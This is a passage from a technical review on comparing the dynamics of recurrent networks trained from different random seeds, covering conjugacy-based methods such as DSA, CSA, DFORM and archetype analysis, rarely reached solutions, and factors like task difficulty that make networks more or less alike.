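which has the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.125, whereas a linear model of x needs only 0.5. No rescaling of y removes the extra eigenvalue.

A relabelling turns every measurement of one system into a measurement of the other. DSA's search assumes that this preserves the length of each measurement, which is its root-mean-square value over the states. Godara and colleagues state the general condition, which is that the relabelling must preserve the distribution of states used for the average. Even the relabelling y = 3x doesn't meet this condition if the distribution is uniform.

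For recorded activity, the condition is less demanding than it sounds. If one network's recorded states are exactly the relabelled states of the other, the relabelling preserves the distribution of the data, which DSA's rescaling uses. The problem in the cubic example remains, since a limited set of components from one system may not correspond to a limited set from the other. How much this matters depends on the systems. DSA distances stayed small when Ostrow and colleagues bent a ring attractor nonlinearly, perhaps because bending a steady rotation only adds multiples of its frequency, which the original activity may already have contained.

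### Matching operators without a relabelling

Two systems can also have perfectly matching Koopman operators without being conjugate. Godara and colleagues demonstrate this with Bernoulli shifts. The state of a Bernoulli shift is a sequence of symbols, infinite in both directions, and each update shifts the sequence by one place. One of their systems uses two equally likely symbols, the other uses three equally likely symbols, and each also includes a bit that never changes.

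A row returns to its starting arrangement after n steps only if it repeats the same n symbols. With the extra bit included, one system has 2 × 2ⁿ such states and the other has 2 × 3ⁿ, which gives 4 and 6 for n = 1. A conjugacy would match these states one to one, so the two systems are not conjugate.

The operators match anyway because both move basic measurements along endless chains, apart from measurements that never change. For example, a measurement that depends on the symbols in places 4 and 7 depends on places 5 and 8 one step later, then on 6 and 9, and so on. Three symbols allow more measurements at each place than two, but both systems have a countably infinite number of chains, so the chains can be paired off. The pairing preserves the lengths of measurements and the angles between them, so the match is orthogonal. It doesn't come from a relabelling of states, because a relabelling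 must also preserve products, so that a measurement that is the product of two others is still their product afterwards.

The counterexample shows that even perfect knowledge of the operators would not be enough to determine whether two systems are conjugate. But it is very different from trained networks, and DSA compares small fitted matrices rather than whole operators. In practice, limited recordings are a more likely source of false matches. For example, a unit with two stable memories and a unit with a continuous line of stable states both stop changing once they settle. If the recordings contain only settled states, DSA can fit multiplication by 1 to both systems, although they are not conjugate.

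The Koopman operator may still be useful for comparison. Bollt argues in *On Matching, and Even Rectifying, Dynamical Systems through Koopman Operator Eigenfunctions* that the operator and its spectrum are particularly well suited to matching systems by conjugacy. Godara and colleagues also keep the operator and change only which alignments the comparison allows.

### Searching over relabellings

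Their alternative is conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which starts from candidate relabellings and works out the alignment that each one implies. It has five steps:

1. Choose a list of measurements for each system, Φ(x) and Ψ(y), and fit the matrices A_x and A_y that best predict their values one step later.
2. Choose a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, where θ is an adjustable parameter.
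3. For a given θ, find by least squares the matrix P_θ that best converts one system's measurements into the other's, so that Ψ(h_θ(x)) ≈ P_θ Φ(x) over a set of sample states.
4. Calculate the mismatch ‖P_θ A_x − A_y P_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖.
5. Try a grid of values of θ, refine the search around the best ones, and report the smallest mismatch.

The fourth step tests how closely the fitted matrices satisfy the conjugacy equation. For W and its stretched copy, the measurements could be the two coordinates, and the family could stretch the second axis by θ. At θ = 3, P_θ equals S and the mismatch is exactly 0. P_θ doesn't have to be square, so the two lists of measurements can have different lengths.

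Godara and colleagues tested CSA on the logistic map, kx(1 − x), a one-dimensional system that settles to a fixed point when k is 2 and is chaotic when k is 4. They took ten values of k and calculated the distances between all pairs. They then described one side of each comparison with waves (Fourier functions) and the other with polynomials. Because this changes only the description and not the dynamics, the pattern of distances should stay the same. In another test, they relabelled one side with

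h_θ(x) = x + θ sin(πx).

At the largest θ used, 0.30, this nearly doubles the spacing between states close to 0 and shrinks the spacing between states close to 1 to about 6% of its original size.

They also tested the version of DSA that uses delays by comparing a system that moves steadily towards ½ with copies of it relabelled by wavy functions. Each copy is conjugate to the original, so the ideal distance is 0.

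| Test | Ideal result | CSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves against polynomials: correlation with the original distances | 1 | 0.977 | 0.671 |
| Waves against polynomials: normalised error | 0 | 0.212 | 0.741 |
| Relabelled logistic maps: correlation at the strongest distortions | 1 | close to 1 | below 0.5 |
| Relabelled steady decay: distance | 0 | at most about 0.08 | 0.5 to 0.8 for clear distortions |

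In the last row, the DSA distance is divided by the square root of the number of components. CSA also recovered the right value of θ for the logistic maps.

These numbers favour CSA partly because of how the experiments were designed. To isolate the mathematical point, Godara and colleagues used only one-dimensional systems and always gave CSA a family that contained the true relabelling. Their delay-based version of DSA also omits the rescaling to equal variance, so some of its error might not occur in the original method. Nonlinear relabellings would still cause errors, for the reason the cubic example shows.

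For two trained networks with 128 units each, nobody knows which family of maps to search. If the family is too narrow, CSA will miss an existing conjugacy. Godara and colleagues suggest invertible neural networks as a more flexible family but did not test them.

Too flexible a map can also make different systems appear to match. A continuous, invertible map can squeeze nearly all of one system's sample states into a tiny region around a fixed point of the other. The second system's measurements are then almost constant over the samples, and stay so after a step. If the list of measurements includes a constant, as the Fourier list does, the mismatch will be close to 0 whatever the first system does. A flexible version of CSA would need a penalty on such maps, or a test in the opposite direction.

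### Transporting arrows between state spaces

Chen and colleagues' method, DFORM, uses a neural network to search for a relabelling, in the form of a smooth, invertible map φ from one network's state space to the other's. It works with systems written in terms of rates of change, which attach an arrow to every state to show where it is heading. DFORM checks whether the arrows transported by φ point the same way as the other network's own arrows.

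A map that moves the state x to y = φ(x) turns the arrow f(x) into a = D f(x), where D is the matrix of derivatives of φ at x. If b is the second network's own arrow at y, the loss at that state is

(1/n) ‖ a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖ ‖²,

where n is the number of units. This equals (2/n)(1 − cos α), where α is the angle between the arrows.

For example, suppose one system circles the origin, with the arrow (−v, u) at each state (u, v). A copy stretched by S has the arrow (−v/3, 3u). At the state (1, 1), the two arrows are 39 degrees apart. But S moves that state to (1, 3) and its arrow to (−1, 3), which is the copy's arrow there, so the loss is 0.

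The final score is the average cosine between the arrows. DFORM calculates it in both directions and reports the lower value, which Chen and colleagues call the orbital similarity. It is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular on average. DFORM draws its sample states from a fixed distribution in each network's own state space. Chen and colleagues warn that if the map determined where the comparison takes place, it could hide a mismatch by squeezing or spreading the samples.

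The map has two parts, a linear transformation and a flow that bends the space gradually. Running the flow backwards undoes the bending, so the map is guaranteed to be invertible. DFORM first trains the linear part alone, then both parts together. For two oscillators whose cycles had different shapes, a linear map reached an average cosine of 0.904 in one direction, and the full map reached 0.971.

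By default, DFORM ignores speed, so two oscillations that follow the same path at different speeds match perfectly. Conjugacy is stricter because it requires both cycles to take the same time. Chen and colleagues also provide a version that takes speed into account.

For networks that update in discrete steps, a natural choice of arrow is the change in one step, F(h) − h, but this works well only when the steps are small. If W and −W were treated as flows in this way, their states would both spiral into the origin, although they actually circle it forever.

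### DFORM on recurrent networks

Chen and colleagues tested DFORM on tanh networks with 16 to 128 units. They constructed the weights instead of training them, and most of the networks had one stable state, two stable states or an oscillation. They transformed each network's state space with a random matrix, then used only the linear part of DFORM's map to align the original with the transformed version.

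To check the result, Chen and colleagues measured whether the map carried the original network's stable fixed points to those of the transformed network. If the matrix was a rotation or reflection, the cosine between the predicted and true positions was nearly 1, even with 128 units. For other matrices it was generally above 0.9. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers ran the training five times and kept the run with the best match between fixed points, the same measure they reported.

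Some of the discarded runs matched the Jacobians at the origin very well but put the other fixed points in the wrong places. This can happen because many maps have the same effect on a linear system. If H turns the matrix A into HAH⁻¹, then so does HA, provided A is invertible, because the extra A cancels with its inverse. In a nonlinear network, HA and H generally send the fixed points to different places. Chen and colleagues conclude that aligning linear approximations isn't enough to align nonlinear networks. They add that the problem is much smaller if the map must be a rotation or reflection, as in DSA.

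A score below 1 doesn't rule out equivalence either. In a test on 16-dimensional linear systems, again with linear maps, pairs with the same number of growing directions generally had average scores above 0.8. Scores fell gradually as the difference in the number of growing directions increased. A single cut-off would therefore be hard to defend without comparison pairs whose relation is known.

DFORM can also compare a large network with a lower-dimensional template. It searches the network's state space for a low-dimensional surface on which the arrows match the template's. In an 18-dimensional system, this search located a saddle limit cycle, a loop that attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along others. Ordinary simulation misses such loops, as it does saddle points, and a search for fixed points doesn't look for them.

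Chen and colleagues then matched a limit-cycle template to 30 models with 100 units each, fitted to brain scans of people at rest. Models with a stable limit cycle scored above about 0.8. Some models without one also scored highly, so a high score shows the arrows are similar but doesn't prove a cycle exists.

The largest alignment, between two 100-dimensional systems, took about 20 minutes on a graphics processor. At that rate, comparing all 1,225 pairs among 50 seeds would take 17 days, or nearly three months with five runs per pair.

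### A line attractor that resembles two different systems

Another of Chen and colleagues' tests shows how much orbital similarity differs from a yes-or-no test of conjugacy. The test uses two ReLU units that inhibit each other and have a line of stable states, so the difference between their activities can store a value. A small change to the weights destroys the line. One kind of change leaves a single stable point in the middle, so the stored value fades. Another leaves a stable point near each end and a saddle between them, so the value drifts towards one of two extremes.

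Chen and colleagues compared the line attractor with two versions of each altered system, with weight changes of size 0.1 and 0.3. The two versions with a single stable point matched each other almost perfectly, as did the two with a pair of stable points, but similarity between these groups was much lower. The line attractor was quite similar to both groups, although it is not conjugate to any of the four systems.

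Chen and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because all of these systems can behave similarly when the weight changes are small. It also means orbital similarity, unlike conjugacy, does not divide networks into separate classes. Here the line attractor resembles both groups, which don't resemble each other, so a cluster analysis could place it with either.

The matches within the groups are near-perfect partly because the comparison ignores speed. Tripling the weight change makes a stored value fade three times as fast, which matters a great deal for a memory. The version of DFORM that takes speed into account would be more informative for networks like these, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

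### Comparing networks with ideal types

Ságodi and Park (2025) note in *Dynamical Archetype Analysis* that networks compute in a limited time, while classifying them by their attractors describes their long-run behavior. So they compare each network with a small library of ideal systems: a single stable point, two stable points, a line attractor with ends, a ring attractor and a limit cycle.

For each archetype, the method learns a smooth, invertible map Φ from the archetype's state space to the network's. It translates a recorded starting state into the archetype, runs the archetype for the length of the recording, and translates the result back. The loss is the average squared gap between this path and the recorded one:

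(1/n) Σ ‖x_i − Φ(g^i(Φ⁻¹(x_0)))‖²,

where x_i is the i-th recorded state after the start and g^i(z) is the archetype's state at the same time if it starts from z. Unlike DFORM's default score, this loss depends on speed, and it requires only recorded trajectories, not the network's equations.

Almost any archetype might fit if the map is contorted enough, so Ságodi and Park report a complexity score alongside the loss. The score adds up how far the map's matrix of derivatives differs from the identity matrix across the space. A good archetype reproduces the trajectories with a simple map. There is no fixed rule for choosing between two archetypes when one fits slightly better but needs a much more complicated map.

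In one experiment, Ságodi and Park disturbed a ring attractor so that its continuous ring of stable states broke up. Even a small break of this kind ends conjugacy, but the distance from the ideal ring grew only slowly as the disturbance increased. A recurrent network trained to integrate velocity, whose slow states formed a ring, also matched the ring archetype. Three oscillators with differently shaped cycles matched the limit cycle archetype best. DSA did not clearly identify either the disturbed ring or the oscillators.

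Ságodi and Park had no archetype for a system with two separate line attractors, and the closest match was the archetype with two stable points. This match captures the choice between two regions but loses the continuous value that each line can store. Ságodi and Park note that a poor fit to every archetype can mean either that the library of archetypes is too small or that the maps are not flexible enough.

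Friedman, Moriel and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Nonlinear Dynamics via Smooth Prototype Equivalences*, also match data to simple prototypes, but they compare vector-field arrows, using a loss based on an early version of DFORM. Their method needs only scattered states and estimated velocities, not whole trajectories. Given 50 such measurements from a two-dimensional system, it chose the correct prototype out of four about 70% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The prototypes were clockwise and anticlockwise versions of a limit cycle and of a spiral into a stable point. This classification is stricter than conjugacy, because the clockwise and anticlockwise versions are conjugate by reflection.

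Prototypes would make large populations of seeds easier to handle, since matching 50 networks to five prototypes takes 250 fits instead of 1,225 pairwise comparisons. However, two networks with the same best prototype may still differ in ways that the library doesn't represent. These methods have so far had little testing across seeds. The main experiments in the papers on CSA, DFORM and archetypes do not compare a population of networks trained on one task from different random seeds.

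### Is conjugacy the right standard?

The two ReLU units show why conjugacy can be too strict. A weight change of 0.001 makes the stored difference fade by about 3% over ten time constants (a time constant is the time scale on which a unit responds), and the opposite change makes it grow by about 3%. If a trial ended then, the two altered networks and the perfect line attractor would perform almost equally well, but no two of the three are conjugate.

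Training is very unlikely to produce a perfect line attractor, so this problem affects any task that requires a network to store a continuous quantity. A network trained from one seed might have five isolated fixed points along an almost stationary line, while a network trained from another has seven. These would count as different solutions under a strict test, even if the drift between the points is too slow to affect any trial.

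Ságodi and Park support the move to a limited time with a mathematical bound. If a disturbance changes every arrow by at most δ, and L limits how quickly the arrows vary from one state to the next, two trajectories from the same start differ after time t by at most

(δ/L)(e^{Lt} − 1).

With δ = 0.001 and L = 1, the bound is 0.0017 at t = 1 but 22 at t = 10, so it guarantees similar behaviour only for short times. Over longer times, a researcher has to measure how far the trajectories separate.

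In other respects, conjugacy is too loose, because it concerns the update rule under a fixed input and ignores how the network receives pulses and produces outputs. Consider a flip-flop unit with the rule

h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + wx_t).

Without input, the network's stable memories are −0.96 and 0.96, whatever the value of w. If it holds 0.96 and receives a pulse of −1, the result depends on w. With w = 3, the pulse moves it to about −0.8, and it settles at −0.96. With w = 1, the pulse moves it only to 0.72, and it returns to 0.96. The two versions have identical dynamics between pulses, but only the one with w = 3 can do the task. Reversing the sign of the readout would also leave the dynamics unchanged, but it would make every answer wrong.

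One could require a single relabelling h to work for every input u and to preserve the output:

h(F(x, u)) = G(h(x), u) and readout_y(h(x)) = readout_x(x).

But two networks that meet these conditions and start from corresponding states give identical outputs for every input sequence. If they also meet the conditions of Albertini and Sontag's theorem, their weights are the same except for the numbering of the units and sign flips. An exact standard that includes inputs and outputs is therefore almost as strict as comparing the weights directly, and networks trained from different seeds would rarely meet it.

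A useful comparison of seeds has to allow an approximate match and cover only the inputs, states and durations that the task involves. Existing methods do only part of this. DFORM can handle inputs that stay constant for a period, but not yet continuously varying inputs, and Ságodi and Park have analysed only systems without input. Even with constant inputs, aligning two networks separately under each input would not be enough, because each alignment could use a different map.

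Godara and colleagues accept that conjugacy is a strong standard and that weaker ones may suit other purposes. They advise choosing a measure that fits the scientific claim. To claim that networks trained from two seeds store a memory in the same way, for example, a researcher would need to state how long the memory must last, which inputs may disturb it and how much error still counts as a match.

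## Solutions that a new seed does not reach

Training many networks from different seeds shows which solutions gradient descent tends to find, but it can miss solutions that gradient descent rarely reaches.

If a training procedure reaches a solution from 1% of random starts, a set of 40 networks will miss it with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. A solution reached from 7% of starts will still be missing from about one such set in twenty. Using more seeds makes rare solutions more likely to appear, but it can't produce a solution that gradient descent never reaches from the usual starting weights.

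### Why networks reuse the attractors they have

Turner and Barak (2023), in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, found a solution that is stable under further training but is almost never reached by training from random initial weights. They trained 30 networks on pairs of tasks, each with its own input and output channel. In each task, the network receives pulses of varying size, and the output required between pulses determines what kind of attractor it needs. For example, holding one of two values requires two fixed points, while other tasks require a limit cycle or a line attractor.

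In the "gated" version, each trial involves one task, and training ignores the other task's output. In the "orthogonal" version, the other task's output must be zero. A gated network can use one attractor for both tasks or a separate attractor for each. Nearly all the gated networks used the same attractor for both tasks, so a linear classifier could not separate the two tasks' states. The orthogonal networks formed separate attractors.

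A network that solves the orthogonal version also solves the gated one, since it gets the active output right. Turner and Barak started gated training from the orthogonal solutions, with added noise, and the attractors stayed separate. Separate attractors therefore also solve the gated tasks, but someone who trained only from random starts would almost never see them. They call this preference for the simplest sufficient dynamics a "simplicity bias".

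They trace the bias to the order in which training creates attractors. At first, the only stable state is at the origin, and the network eventually returns there after any input. Training changes the recurrent weights until an eigenvalue at the origin exceeds 1 in magnitude. The origin then becomes unstable and a pair of stable points appears, as in the one-unit network h_t = tanh(wh_{t−1}) when w rises above 1. From then on, inputs from both tasks lead to these points. If the network can reduce its error on both tasks using these points, training is unlikely to create another pair. When Turner and Barak trained networks on two to six fixed-point tasks at once, the number of unstable eigenvalues grew with the number of tasks in the orthogonal version, but the gated networks developed only one.

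### Reused motifs and rings of fixed points

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) found similar reuse in networks trained on 15 tasks from neuroscience. In one task, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction on a circle, stores it through a delay and then outputs it. In MemoryAnti, it outputs the opposite direction.

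To test whether two tasks share a fixed point, Driscoll and colleagues changed the network's input gradually from one task's to the other's:

(1 − α)u_A + αu_B, with α rising from 0 to 1 in small steps.

Driscoll et al. changed a trained network's input in steps from one task's input to another's, and searched for fixed points at every step. They counted a fixed point as shared if it moved smoothly from one end to the other without changing stability. The MemoryPro and MemoryAnti tasks used the same ring of fixed points to store the stimulus direction. A break in the path is weaker evidence that two tasks use different fixed points, because another route between the two inputs might have been smooth.

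Driscoll and colleagues found that small networks share fixed points between tasks, and so do networks nearly ten times as large trained without noise. This counts against their earlier suspicion that small networks share fixed points because they lack room for separate ones. Trained networks also grouped the tasks' stages in similar ways across 48 combinations of architecture and training settings, with three networks each. The researchers think this reflects the common parts of the tasks, though gradient descent may contribute.

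Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, tested whether very different starting weights lead to different solutions. They trained 500 vanilla networks on MemoryPro and varied the standard deviation of the initial recurrent weights, g/√n, with g from 0 to 3. Before training, activity collapses to a single fixed point at low g and is chaotic at high g, where about 40 principal components captured 95% of the variance in one example with g = 2.33. After training, the networks typically had a low-dimensional ring of fixed points whatever the value of g.

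Their explanation concerns how an error at one moment changes the network's behaviour at another. Gradient descent has to act through the weights, which are the same at every time step. In a vanilla network, the correction to the update rule at one moment combines error signals from all other moments, and the weight on each is

k = x·x′ + r·r′,

where x and x′ are the inputs at the two moments and r and r′ are the units' squashed activities. Moments with similar inputs and activity therefore receive similar corrections. If inputs and activity vary along only a few directions, the corrections can follow only a few patterns across trials and time steps. Even at g = 3, Hazelden and colleagues needed only about seven patterns to describe nearly all of this effect.

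This helps to explain why trained dynamics have few dimensions, but not why they form a ring of fixed points, because a limit cycle can also lie in a plane. Qian and Pehlevan cite the result as evidence that networks collapse onto effectively the same minimal solution, a stronger claim than the finding that networks "typically" form a ring. The consistency also has limits. When Hazelden and colleagues trained GRU networks on four related tasks with g between 0 and 10, the way tasks shared activity became less predictable when g was above about 6.

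Ordinary training sometimes finds less simple solutions even to simple tasks. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) describes a flip-flop network that holds its high output at a stable fixed point and its low output on a stable limit cycle. Several solutions were common in Turner and colleagues' timing tasks. The bias is therefore stronger in some tasks than in others. Huang and colleagues examine how task difficulty and network size affect the spread of solutions.

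### Training a network to be different

Qian and Pehlevan look for missing solutions directly. They first train a reference network in the usual way. They then train a second network on the same task, with a penalty if its activity resembles the reference's:

L′ = L + λ S(R₂⊥, R₁⊥).

L is the usual task error. R₁ and R₂ contain the activity of the reference and the new network on the same trials, and ⊥ restricts the comparison to the part of the activity that the readout ignores. S is linear predictivity, the share of the reference network's activity that a linear map can predict from the new network's. The penalty strength λ is 0.05.

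Both networks must produce the same output, so a penalty that included the readout directions would push the new network to get the task wrong. The score should measure how well the new network's activity predicts the reference's. In the opposite direction, irrelevant activity in the new network could lower the score even if that network contained an exact copy of the reference's solution. CCA would also avoid this problem but would require slightly more computation, while DSA would be far too slow to calculate at every training step.

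The procedure can continue with a third network, which the penalty pushes away from both earlier ones. For each task, Qian and Pehlevan compared two alternatives produced in this way with 40 standard networks, ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales (g = 0.01, 0.5, 1 and 1.5). All the networks had 128 tanh units.

**Context-dependent integration.** All 40 standard networks formed a line of approximate fixed points for each context, and each network's activity almost perfectly predicted the others'. The alternative networks oscillated. Their fixed points were unstable and did not directly store the running sum. In the first alternative, the trajectories for the two contexts differed in shape, whereas in standard networks they occupied separate regions of state space. DSA distances between alternative and standard networks were much larger than those among standard networks with different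 initial weight scales.

On the 3-bit flip-flop task, the reference network had the usual eight stable fixed points, one at each corner of a cube. In the first alternative network, no fixed point stabilised any of the eight outputs. The second had a fixed point at each corner, but all eight were unstable. Both alternatives still produced approximately correct outputs, with slight but noticeable errors.

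A network whose states are a nonlinear distortion of the reference's could have low linear predictivity, but it would still have eight stable fixed points. Unless the search missed stable points, the alternatives have different dynamics from the reference.

In the MemoryPro task, standard networks stored the angle on a ring of fixed points. In the first alternative solution, both the activity and the direction in state space that best revealed the stored angle rotated throughout the delay.

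A network that stores an angle in a rotating pattern needs to track how far the pattern has turned. If the pattern turns by 10 degrees per step, a stored angle of 30 degrees appears as 80 degrees after five steps and 130 after ten. A fixed readout would work only if the delay were always the same, but in this task it varies from 10 to 80 steps. A second oscillation at the same frequency could solve this, because the difference between the two phases would stay constant. Qian and Pehlevan note that their solutions resemble an earlier proposal of this kind, but do not show that the networks use exactly this mechanism.

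### Performance outside the training conditions

Qian and Pehlevan then varied the noise in all three tasks. They also varied trial length in integration and the flip-flop. In MemoryPro, they varied the "memory load", which is the delay's share of the combined stimulus and delay periods.

Standard networks usually did better under training conditions. In context-dependent integration, the second alternative did moderately better than the standard networks when noise was very high, and it remained robust on longer trials. In the flip-flop task, most networks performed almost identically, but the second alternative again did better at high noise.

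The contrast was largest on MemoryPro. The first alternative clearly outperformed the standard networks when noise and memory load were both high, but did much worse when memory load was low. The second never outperformed the standard networks, and Qian and Pehlevan think it learned the task less well.

These differences confirm that the alternative solutions are distinct from the standard ones. They are weaker evidence that unusual solutions are more robust, because each task had only two alternative networks and only some of those networks gained an advantage.

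### Three ways to ignore irrelevant evidence

Pagan and colleagues worked out what a solution must look like and used this to find solutions that new seeds had not reached. Their rats heard 1.3 seconds of randomly timed clicks, at an average of 40 per second. Each click came from the left or right and had a low or high pitch. In one context, the rat had to turn towards the side with more clicks. In the other, it had to turn right if most clicks were high and left if most were low.

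Pagan and colleagues assumed that the running total lies on a line attractor, which they call the choice axis. A click pushes the state in some direction i, after which the state relaxes back to the line. The total distance it moves along the line is s·i, where the selection vector s describes how the recurrent dynamics convert a push into lasting movement. To solve the task, a network must make s·i larger when the click's feature is relevant than when it is irrelevant. The difference between the contexts is exactly

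s̄·Δi∥ + s̄·Δi⊥ + Δs·ī.

Bars mark averages over the two contexts, and Δ marks differences between the contexts. The input change Δi has one part parallel to the choice axis and one perpendicular to it. The table gives an invented example of each term, with the choice axis as the first coordinate. Each cell shows the relevant context first and the irrelevant one second.

| Mechanism | Input i | Selection vector s | Position just after the click | Final position |
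|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation (s̄·Δi∥) | (1, 0); (0, 0) | (1, 0); (1, 0) | 1; 0 | 1; 0 |
| Indirect input modulation (s̄·Δi⊥) | (0, 1); (0, 0) | (1, 1); (1, 1) | 0; 0 | 1; 0 |
| Selection vector modulation (Δs·ī) | (0, 1); (0, 1) | (1, 1); (1, 0) | 0; 0 | 1; 0 |

All three mechanisms produce the same final result, but only direct modulation separates the contexts immediately. A real network can combine the mechanisms. If the three terms contribute 10%, 20% and 70% of the difference, for example, those percentages place the network at a point inside a triangle whose corners are the pure mechanisms.

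Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 tanh units from different random starts. They found each network's fixed points, calculated s and i in both contexts, and placed the network in the triangle. The networks were densest near the corner for selection vector modulation.

The researchers then constructed networks for the rest of the triangle by keeping a trained network's recurrent weights and replacing the weights through which the clicks enter. Each of the three terms is a weighted sum of these input weights. A pure mechanism requires only that one term be positive and that the other two, along with the effect of irrelevant clicks, be zero. The zero conditions give three equations in 100 unknown weights, so many choices of weights satisfy them. The constructed networks performed the task, and their average activity looked much like the recordings from rats and monkeys.

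A constructed network has exactly the same fixed points and Jacobians between clicks as the trained network it came from, because only the input weights changed. The two networks respond differently to individual clicks, but a researcher who compared only their fixed points would classify them as the same solution.

A network's place in the triangle also depends on how the researcher describes its state. Pagan and colleagues used the units' activities after the squashing function. In that description, an input's effect depends on how saturated each unit is, which can change with context. An equivalent description uses the activities before squashing. Inputs then enter the same way in both contexts, so every network appears to use selection vector modulation alone. An influential earlier study used this second description, so it could not have detected the other two mechanisms.

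### Where the rats fell

Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats. Because they knew when every click occurred, they could estimate how each click moved activity along the choice axis in each context. In some cases the difference between contexts appeared immediately, as direct modulation predicts, and in others it grew gradually. The pattern varied widely between rats, and even between location and pitch in the same rat.

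This variation also appeared in behaviour. If context acts immediately, the effect of a late click should differ between contexts as much as the effect of an early one. If context acts gradually, the effect of a click just before the decision has too little time to differ much. The neural and behavioural measures had a correlation of −0.73, negative as the theory predicts. The neural measure used clicks from the first half of each trial and the behavioural measure used clicks from the second half, so the correlation does not come from analysing the same clicks twice.

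The recordings could not distinguish indirect input modulation from selection vector modulation, so they place each rat on a scale from fast to slow, not at a particular point in the triangle. The data are compatible with rats using the whole triangle but do not show that they do. Still, the rats with fast responses differ from most of the trained networks, which had little direct modulation.

This weakens Maheswaranathan and colleagues' argument that we should expect a brain to share any feature found in every network that solves the task. The argument depends on the feature being present in every possible solution, but comparing seeds shows only what is common to the solutions that one training procedure tends to find.

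### Are the penalised solutions artificial?

One objection to Qian and Pehlevan's method is that it rewards a network for being unusual, and nothing suggests that brains learn this way. In context-dependent integration, the standard networks resemble the biology more closely. They represent the evidence in stable directions of state space, as neurons recorded in monkeys and rats do, while the alternatives largely do not.

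Qian and Pehlevan reply that researchers also need unrealistic solutions to find out when and why simple ones match the brain. They add that a real circuit could combine both kinds in separate groups of neurons. Some recordings also show memories held in changing activity, and Qian and Pehlevan cite work that found signs of rotating dynamics in monkey prefrontal cortex during working memory.

The reply is convincing as an argument about what is possible. One network that performs the flip-flop task without stable fixed points refutes the claim that the task requires them, however strange its training was. But the network must actually perform the task, and the alternative flip-flop networks made small errors that the reference network did not. The task also rarely required the networks to hold a value for long. Each channel received a pulse every ten steps on average, and only about 4% of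 the gaps between pulses exceeded 30 steps. The result is therefore firm for approximate performance over short gaps, but less certain for a task that requires precise outputs over long ones.

Removing the penalty and continuing to train would be a useful further test. If the network kept its oscillations while its errors fell to the standard level, it would have found a full solution that random starts miss. If it returned to fixed points, the penalty would have been maintaining the oscillations. Turner and Barak's separate attractors have already passed a similar test, and Pagan and colleagues' constructed networks never depended on a similarity penalty, so the evidence for missing solutions does not come from Qian and Pehlevan's method alone.

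## What makes separately trained networks more or less alike

Gradient descent from random starts reaches only some of a task's solutions, and how much those solutions vary depends partly on the researcher's choices. Huang and colleagues measured the effects of four such choices: task difficulty, the strength of feature learning, network size and weight penalties. They trained 50 vanilla tanh networks in each of 68 conditions, 3,400 in total.

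The tasks were the flip-flop, sine-wave generation, delayed discrimination and path integration. In path integration, the network receives a direction and a speed at each step and must report its position in a two- or three-dimensional arena. Training stopped when the error reached a threshold, which ranged from 0.001 for the flip-flop to 0.05 for sine-wave generation and path integration.

### Three measures of spread

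To compare behaviour, Huang and colleagues doubled the delay in delayed discrimination and the length of the whole trial in the other tasks. If L_i is the error of network i on these longer trials and L̄ is the average over N networks, the spread is the standard deviation

σ = √( (1/N) Σ (L_i − L̄)² ).

A spread of 0 means that the networks have equally large errors, but their outputs can still differ. If one network's output is always 0.3 too high and another's is always 0.3 too low, both have a squared error of 0.09, so the spread is 0.

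For dynamics, the measure is the average DSA distance over all 1,225 pairs of networks in a condition. For weights, it is the average over pairs of

min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖,

where W₁ and W₂ are the recurrent matrices and P ranges over all renumberings of the units. Huang and colleagues checked the search for P by randomly renumbering each network's units, and it correctly found a distance of 0 from the original. This shows that the search can recover an exact match. When two networks really differ, it may still miss the best renumbering and report too large a distance.

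### Harder tasks

Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle proposes that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should be more alike. If "harder" means that every solution to the harder task also solves the easier one, then the harder task's solutions are a subset of the easier task's by definition. But the solutions in a subset can be farther apart on average than those in the full set. For example, if the solutions to an easy task lie at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, and only those at 0 and 10 solve a harder one, the average distance between solutions rises from 6.7 to 10. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether harder tasks make networks more alike.

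Huang and colleagues made tasks harder in three ways. They added independent channels, so that the flip-flop grew from 3 bits to 32. They lengthened the delay in delayed discrimination. In the same task, they required some networks to report the size of the difference between the two pulses as well as its sign, which added line attractors to the dynamics. Each change made the networks' dynamics more similar and reduced the spread of errors on longer trials, but made their weights differ more.

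The results for dynamics and weights also held for GRU networks generating sine waves and for vanilla networks predicting the next step of a chaotic system with 16 to 32 variables.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the principle for feedforward networks. If an invertible linear map relates the activity of two networks at each of two neighbouring layers, then every unit in the earlier layer that one network uses for the task has a counterpart in the other network, up to rescaling. At least a fraction m/d of the units in that layer are matched, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that the task requires.

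A rough calculation shows why this might favour harder tasks. Three tanh units can solve the 3-bit flip-flop, so if the bound applied to a 128-unit recurrent network, it would guarantee a match for at most about 2% of the units (3/128). A 32-bit version built the same way would use 32 units, which would raise this limit to 25%. Yamins and Nayebi prove their theorems for ReLU and softplus units and only expect them to extend to recurrent networks. A further theorem requires a match only at the final layer, but it assumes that the networks have no redundant units, which may not be true of large trained networks.

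Networks trained on an easy task can still turn out alike. Nearly all of Turner and Barak's gated networks shared attractors between tasks, although separate attractors would also have worked.

### Lazy and rich learning

In lazy learning, a network's weights and internal features change little, and training mainly combines the responses that the random starting weights already provide. In rich learning, also called feature learning, the weights and hidden activity change substantially to suit the task. A single parameter, γ, sets the balance in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The output of a network with n units is

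y = (1/(γn)) Σ w_i tanh(h_i),

where w_i is the readout weight of unit i.

For the output to be 1, the average of the products w_i tanh(h_i) must equal γ. Before training, the products have random signs and largely cancel, so with 128 units and readout weights of typical size 1, their average is usually no larger than about 0.09. If γ is 0.1, a small adjustment is enough. If γ is 1, the network's activity and readout must align far more closely, which requires larger changes.

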